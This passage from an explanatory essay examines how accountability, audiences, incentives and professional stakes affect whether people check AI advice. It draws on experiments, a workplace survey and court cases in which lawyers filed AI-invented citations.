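The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the quality of decisions. People who got the reminder agreed more strongly that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible (3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 with basic instructions), but they had barely checked more. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the first job, the plausible range is from about 4 fewer detailed pages to 8 more.

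Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons for this result. The first comes from earlier research, in which people did better when they were responsible for how they made a decision than for how it turned out. That doesn't fit very well here, because the reminder told people to expect questions about their reasoning. The second is that everyone in an experiment expects the researchers to judge them, so the people with basic instructions may have felt accountable too. This seems more plausible, and it would make accountability look less effective in many experiments than it is.

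In both this experiment and Skitka's, people changed their behavior after learning how the system or its users make mistakes, but learning that they had to check had no clear effect. People can know that they have to check without knowing what to look for.

### When other people can see who follows the AI

An audience can also make people use advice worse. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 Americans recruited online to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they chose a category, saw the AI's answer, and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. They won $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was right, so they had a financial reason to use the AI well.

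Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two, with their camera on, to find out whether they had won. Half the participants knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. Almog made all the calls, one participant at a time. No employer, colleague or other participant could see the figure, and participants used an ID instead of their name. The impression they made couldn't affect their earnings. Since both groups showed their faces to a stranger, the call itself can't explain the difference between them.

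| | Switching kept private | Switching reviewed on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| First answer right | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Final answer right | 80.9% | 78.2% |

People who expected a review switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often, and their final accuracy was 2.7 points lower. A participant who switched every time the AI disagreed would have scored 85%, more than either group, so both groups relied on the AI too little, and expecting a review made this underreliance worse. The review had no clear effect on how long people took over their first answer or the decision to switch, so there is no sign that they rejected more advice because they were checking it more carefully.

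Almog estimates that these people replaced advice that was right 85% of the time with answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time. For every 100 images, they rejected the AI's answer on 4.5 more and lost 2.7 right answers. If *x* is the accuracy of the answers they kept, then

4.5 × 0.85 − 4.5 × *x* = 2.7

which gives *x* = 0.25. This assumes that the advice they rejected was as accurate as the AI's answers in general. But they could reject an answer only when it differed from their own, and the AI was probably less accurate on those images, since an answer that both the person and the AI give is usually right. If so, both percentages are too high.

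The gap between them is more reliable. Each extra rejection lost people about 0.6 right answers on average (2.7/4.5). The AI was right on about 38 more images in every 100 than people's first answers were, all of them among the 55 or so images where the two disagreed. Rejecting the AI's answer on one of those 55 at random would therefore lose 38/55, or about 0.7 right answers. So the extra rejections were hardly better than random, though the estimates are too uncertain to be precise about this.

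Some participants seem to have known that they were holding back. Of the 110 people who expected a review, 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 of the 110 who didn't expect one. More of those expecting a review also felt uncomfortable about the call (42, compared with 27).

The review may also have led people to think that Almog wanted them to use the AI less. Almog kept the wording neutral and argues that the experiment was partly meant to capture how people react to what an authority figure might think, because employees react to this too.

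In an exploratory analysis, participants from ethnic minorities accounted for nearly the whole effect. The review reduced switching by almost 10 points more among them than among white participants, who hardly responded to it. If this is right, making AI use visible could put minority employees at a disadvantage. But each group had only about 40 minority participants, and Almog also looked for differences by gender and age, so another experiment would have to confirm the result.

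### Looking independent and looking objective

The acceptance rule can include concern about how following the AI looks to others. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time, and for whom thinking costs 2 cents, now earns 50 cents for a right answer and loses 50 cents for a wrong one. With a dollar at stake, they accept any AI that is right at least 68% of the time. If being seen to follow the AI is embarrassing enough to feel like losing 10 cents, whether or not the answer is right, the threshold rises to 78%. They then turn down an AI that is right 75% of the time, even though it is more accurate than they are.

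Reputation can also make people rely on AI too much. Suppose instead that nobody minds being seen to follow the AI, and that people are more forgiving of its mistakes, so a wrong answer costs only 20 cents if it came from the AI. Accepting is now worth 50 × P(AI right) − 20 × P(AI wrong), and solving alone is still worth 18 cents. The threshold falls to about 54%, so the person accepts answers from an AI much less accurate than they are, because its mistakes cost them less than their own. Almog cites evidence from Alex Albright that algorithmic recommendations may give judges similar protection from blame when they make visible mistakes.

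In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) found that people may also rely on an algorithm when they expect scrutiny. Participants imagined that they owned a house and estimated its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report the figure in a business loan application. They then saw an estimate from either an estate agent or an algorithm and could revise their own. People who knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy gave the algorithm more weight for the loan application than for the decision to sell.

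Aghazadeh and colleagues had not specifically predicted this result, so they ran a further experiment to explain it. People preferred the algorithm to the estate agent more strongly when their goal was to be objective than when it was to be accurate. The researchers conclude that people value algorithms when they want to look objective.

Scrutiny also affected how people responded to information about the algorithm's accuracy. People deciding whether to sell relied on the algorithm more after learning that its accuracy was high but imperfect. For the loan application, the same information increased reliance less, perhaps because people who expect criticism pay more attention to possible mistakes. The main measure was weight on advice, so these results don't show whether scrutiny led to better estimates.

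Scrutiny reduced reliance on the AI in Almog's experiment but could increase reliance on the algorithm in this one. In both, participants may have been guessing what would impress their audience. It may be more impressive to manage without help on a simple task like naming a blurred image, but to have an impartial source for a figure on a loan application. Either way, the audience's opinion is not evidence of whether the advice is right.

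Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people learned about it before deciding and didn't know what their audience wanted. People who know what the audience wants can simply provide it, but without that knowledge they have to prepare for any objection, and the best way to prepare is to work out whether the decision is sound.

It also matters what the audience sees. Almog reviewed only how often people switched, which, like the override rate, doesn't measure whether they switched at the right times. Participants could move that figure in the direction they thought looked better without making better decisions. If Almog had asked why they kept their answer on a particular image, wanting to look independent would not have been a good reason. The students in the flight simulator had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance,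 which they could improve only by catching the aid's mistakes.

An employer may also be able to remove the embarrassment. Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills of child protection workers who decided which reported families to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult an algorithm openly in team meetings, and the workers made better decisions with it. Almog thinks this may have reduced the stigma of using the tool. But the workers also learned that the algorithm knew only the family's background, while they alone had the details of the call reporting the family. That gave them a good reason to overrule it in some cases and a way to explain their decision if asked.

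## Office workers, lawyers and real consequences

Most participants in experiments with AI advice could gain or lose a few dollars at most, but a professional who accepts bad advice can lose a client, a job or a licence to practise. Larger consequences might lead to much more checking. However, consequences at work often come late or not at all, and many jobs reward speed as well as accuracy. The evidence from real work is weaker than the evidence from experiments, because much of it comes from self-reports or from cases in which something went wrong.

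### Playing a loan officer for a few cents

In many studies of AI advice, online workers play the part of someone with serious responsibilities, such as a loan officer or a recruiter. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed how 97 such papers described participants' pay. Of these, 83 mention a basic payment and 52 mention a bonus, most often for accuracy. One study paid 5 cents for each right answer and took away 2 cents for each wrong one. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts. Thirty-six papers give a purpose for the payments, usually to make the experiment more realistic, but only 12 discuss how pay might have affected the results.

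Kaur and colleagues argue that when people take part for money, the payment can replace the imagined stakes as their main motive. A participant deciding whether a stranger gets a loan may put in only as much thought as a few cents seem to justify. The review doesn't test this claim. If it were true, the acceptance rule implies that someone who cared only about money would accept whatever the AI suggested when payment was flat, because a right answer would earn no more than a wrong one. People in the first maze experiment rejected many wrong suggestions without a bonus, so participants must have other motives, but the strength of these motives may differ in a real loan officer.

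Researchers could pay participants specifically for rejecting wrong advice. Kaur and colleagues considered this for an earlier study of trip planning, which paid 20 pence for each right answer. They decided against it because they wanted to find out how people rely on AI when nobody rewards them for relying on it well.

Paying much more would not solve the problem either. Even a month's income barely improved the students' answers in Nairobi. A laboratory bonus of any size also differs from most consequences at work because researchers mark every answer, while a professional's mistake may never be discovered. To someone who weighs only the average cost, a 1% chance of a $3,000 penalty matters as much as a certain loss of $30.

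### What office workers report

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, including programmers, office administrators and teachers. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked each person to describe three real tasks from their job and say whether they had thought critically about each one. The survey gave examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or verifying that code was accurate.

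Participants reported thinking critically on 555 (59%) of the 936 tasks the researchers analysed. They also explained in their own words why they had or hadn't done so.

| Reason | Effect on critical thinking | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a bad outcome | Encouraged it | 116 |
| Improving the work | Encouraged it | 74 |
| Developing their skills | Encouraged it | 13 |
| Trusting or relying on the AI | Discouraged it | 83 |
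| Not knowing how to improve the AI's answer | Discouraged it | 72 |
| Being unable to judge the answer | Discouraged it | 58 |
| Seeing the task as trivial | Discouraged it | 55 |
| Lack of time | Discouraged it | 44 |
| Seeing checking as someone else's job | Discouraged it | 11 |

These numbers reflect which reasons came to mind, so they don't measure how common each reason was. Someone who didn't mention time may still have been short of it.

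The comments suggest that people check more when a mistake would hurt them. One participant double-checked a record of their training as a pharmacist because an error might lead to suspension. But a sales representative who risked dismissal for missing a daily quota used AI to save time and had little opportunity to think about the results. Both had their livelihood at stake, but the pharmacist's depended on accuracy and the sales representative's on speed. Under the acceptance rule, a quota pushes people towards accepting the AI's answer because it makes each minute of checking harder to spare without raising the stakes of getting the answer right.

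For each task, participants also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves on five-point scales. Each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that they reported critical thinking. Someone who would otherwise report it on 60% of tasks would then report it on about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output raised them by about 36%. People who generally reflected more on their work also reported more critical thinking. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for these other factors.

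The acceptance rule predicts this pattern, since people should accept more from an AI they consider accurate and less when they think they can do better. But the survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. They may have been confident about tasks the AI does well, where checking is less useful. Or they may have checked first and lost confidence after finding mistakes.

The survey relies entirely on self-report. Nobody watched the participants work or tested whether the AI's answers were right, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused needing less effort to use AI with needing less effort to think critically. Participants also weren't asked to rate how much depended on each task, so the evidence about stakes comes from their own explanations. People who believe they check whenever it matters may be wrong.

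The Los Angeles Times' *Attorneys used AI to write court filings, cited fake legal decisions* (2026) has an example of a mistaken report of this kind. A California lawyer had used AI for part of a brief, a written argument to a court. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyer wrote that they had "independently verified" the brief's accuracy. After the court raised its concerns again, the lawyer admitted being unable to confirm that one of the cited cases existed. (The State Bar of California filed misconduct charges, on which its court had not ruled when the article appeared in April 2026.)

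### High stakes often come with other difficulties

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 698 American participants to compare decisions with different stakes. Each participant read about one decision by an AI system and imagined that it concerned them. The six decisions were a refused loan, a good and a bad medical diagnosis, a warning that they would arrive 20 minutes late, and a good and a bad film recommendation. Participants then rated their motivation, opportunity and ability to think about the decision.

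Participants rated the refused loan, the bad diagnosis and the late arrival as higher in stakes and more urgent than the film recommendations. They were also more motivated to look into the refused loan and the bad diagnosis than into either film recommendation. But those who read about a diagnosis felt less able to make sense of the information by themselves, and those who read about the late arrival felt they had less opportunity to consider it thoroughly.

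These results help explain why high stakes may not lead people to check AI advice well at work, since careful thought takes ability as well as motivation. A patient with a worrying diagnosis may be highly motivated but unable to understand the test results, and someone who does understand them can run out of time to check the advice when a deadline is tight.

The survey can't isolate the effect of stakes, because a diagnosis differs from a film recommendation in many other ways. It also doesn't show what people would do. Respondents were rating decisions an AI had already made about them, rather than advice they could accept or reject. A better test would keep the decision the same and vary only the stakes, for instance by describing the same loan as paying for either a holiday or an operation.

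### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Hundreds of lawyers have filed documents that cite cases or quotations invented by AI, even though lawyers seem like the people most likely to check AI advice. They are trained to find and read legal sources, their opponents have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and a court can fine or suspend them. An invented case is also nearly as easy to expose as a maze path that goes through a wall, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether the case exists.

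Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, contains court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-hallucinated material. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number of American cases involving lawyers was 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

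*LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, describes how a law firm came to file invented citations. The firm's opening brief for a family seeking asylum cited two cases that did not exist and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments in the firm's briefs. The firm had banned them from using generative AI and told them to check their citations. A licensed lawyer reviewed and signed the brief, but no licensed lawyer read the cases it cited.

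A second lawyer at the firm noticed the invented cases while preparing to argue in court. The government's lawyers had not pointed them out. The firm then told the court that the citations were typing errors and offered two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the points in the brief. At the hearing, the second lawyer repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI, but finally conceded that it was possible. Both lawyers later accepted that AI was the probable source.

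The Ninth Circuit suspended them from practising before it for six months and, according to Vaquill, fined them $2,500 each. It said the penalty was so severe because the lawyers had repeatedly misled it, and that it might have been more lenient if they had corrected the error early and honestly. So the suspension doesn't show what a lawyer risks merely by failing to check. The clients won their appeal despite the invented citations.

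Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, describes a similar case in another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. The brief defended a lawyer whom a trial judge had penalised for failing to investigate a client's claims. It contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the court asked the lawyer who had signed it how they had verified it, the lawyer at first blamed publicly available versions of the cases, and admitted using AI only when asked directly. The court concluded that the lawyer had taken no steps to verify the brief and imposed a $2,500 penalty, again partly because of the misleading answers.

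In both cases, the lawyers had the strongest reason to be careful after the court began asking questions. But by then they also had mistakes to hide, and they defended them instead of investigating them properly. Higher stakes can encourage people to conceal errors as well as prevent them.

### Why they didn't check

One possible explanation is that the lawyers didn't know AI could invent sources. This was more plausible in 2023, when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known American case, cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. In February 2026, Elrod wrote that ignorance of the risk was "certainly no longer" an excuse, if it ever had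 been.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't always lead people to check a particular answer, even when mistakes have just been found in the same document. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft written with Anthropic's Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. It still contained seven invented or misrepresented quotations.

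Time pressure is another likely cause. Charlotin's data suggest that it makes the problem worse, according to The Straits Times. But lawyers explaining themselves to a judge may prefer to say they were busy than that they didn't care. Some errors also take longer to check than others. Searching for a case by name quickly shows whether it exists, but finding out whether a real case supports an argument can require close reading. The Ninth Circuit warns that misrepresenting real cases may do more harm in the long run than citing fake ones, because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss it. Limited access to sources can also make checking harder. The lawyers in *Mata* said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

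Lawyers may also think they are unlikely to be caught. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the opposing lawyers missed or ignored the two invented cases, one of which also appeared in another of the firm's briefs. In a Mississippi dispute described by the law firm Steptoe, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from appearing in that federal district for two years.

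The penalties are often smaller than those in the best-known cases. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median of these payments, which include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, was $3,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries, and some others record only a warning.

Suppose checking a brief takes two hours and a lawyer values each hour at $300. If the only consequence of filing an invented case is a $3,000 payment, checking is worth the $600 only if there is more than a 20% chance that the brief contains an invented case and someone will notice it. If the consequence is a suspension that costs $60,000 in lost income, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Few lawyers are likely to do this calculation, and it leaves out the client's interests and the lawyer's reputation. But it shows how a serious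 penalty can be a weak incentive if it seems unlikely.

The chance of being caught may now be rising. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers have learned to ask for compensation for time spent contesting false citations. In one Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents $59,500. Such payments give lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations.

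The court records most clearly support a fourth explanation, that lawyers leave the checking to someone else. At the firm in *LNU v. Blanche*, the lawyers relied on the law graduates to check citations, and the ban on AI made the lawyers less likely to suspect its use. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* describes a Kansas case in which one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed off on them without checking. A judge fined the four a total of $12,000. Similarly, pairs of students in Skitka's flight simulator experiments made about as many errors as students flying alone.

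Courts hold everyone who signs a document responsible for it, but may not punish them all. In a Delaware case summarised in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. This may be fair, but a lawyer who sees a document late may then risk less by not checking it.

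Delegation can't explain every case. The lawyer in *Fletcher* was the only one to sign the brief, and the Louisiana lawyer ignored a warning from the person who had checked. The explanations also overlap, because a busy lawyer has more reason to delegate, and a lawyer who trusts the AI will see less need to check its work.

### The filings that nobody counts

These cases show that the threat of a fine or suspension doesn't always make professionals check AI output. We can't tell from them how often the threat fails, because Charlotin's database leaves out lawyers who find and delete an invented case before filing, as well as those whose invented cases nobody notices.

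We can't turn the count into a rate without knowing how many documents lawyers prepare with AI. If American lawyers filed 36,100 such documents in the period that produced the 361 cases in 2026, about one in 100 led to a recorded case, which would suggest a common failure. If they filed 3.61 million, about one in 10,000 did, which would suggest that nearly all lawyers either check or are lucky.

Penalties could be making each lawyer more careful even though the total number of cases is rising. More lawyers probably use AI than in 2023, judges and opponents know what to look for, and more people may report cases to the database now that it is better known.

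A random sample of court filings would provide better evidence. Researchers could look up every citation, including those that no judge or opponent had questioned, and calculate what share of filings contain invented ones. They could then compare disputes over large and small sums. But lawyers in large disputes usually have more colleagues to help them, so a lower error rate there might reflect staffing rather than motivation.

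Researchers could also compare courts with different rules on AI. Some courts require lawyers to disclose their use of it. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-written text, but decided that its existing rules were enough, as Elrod explains. If invented citations became rarer after a court introduced a disclosure or certification rule, but not in similar courts without one, the rule probably helped. Researchers would also need records of which cited cases lawyers opened before filing, to tell whether lawyers were checking more or just using AI less.
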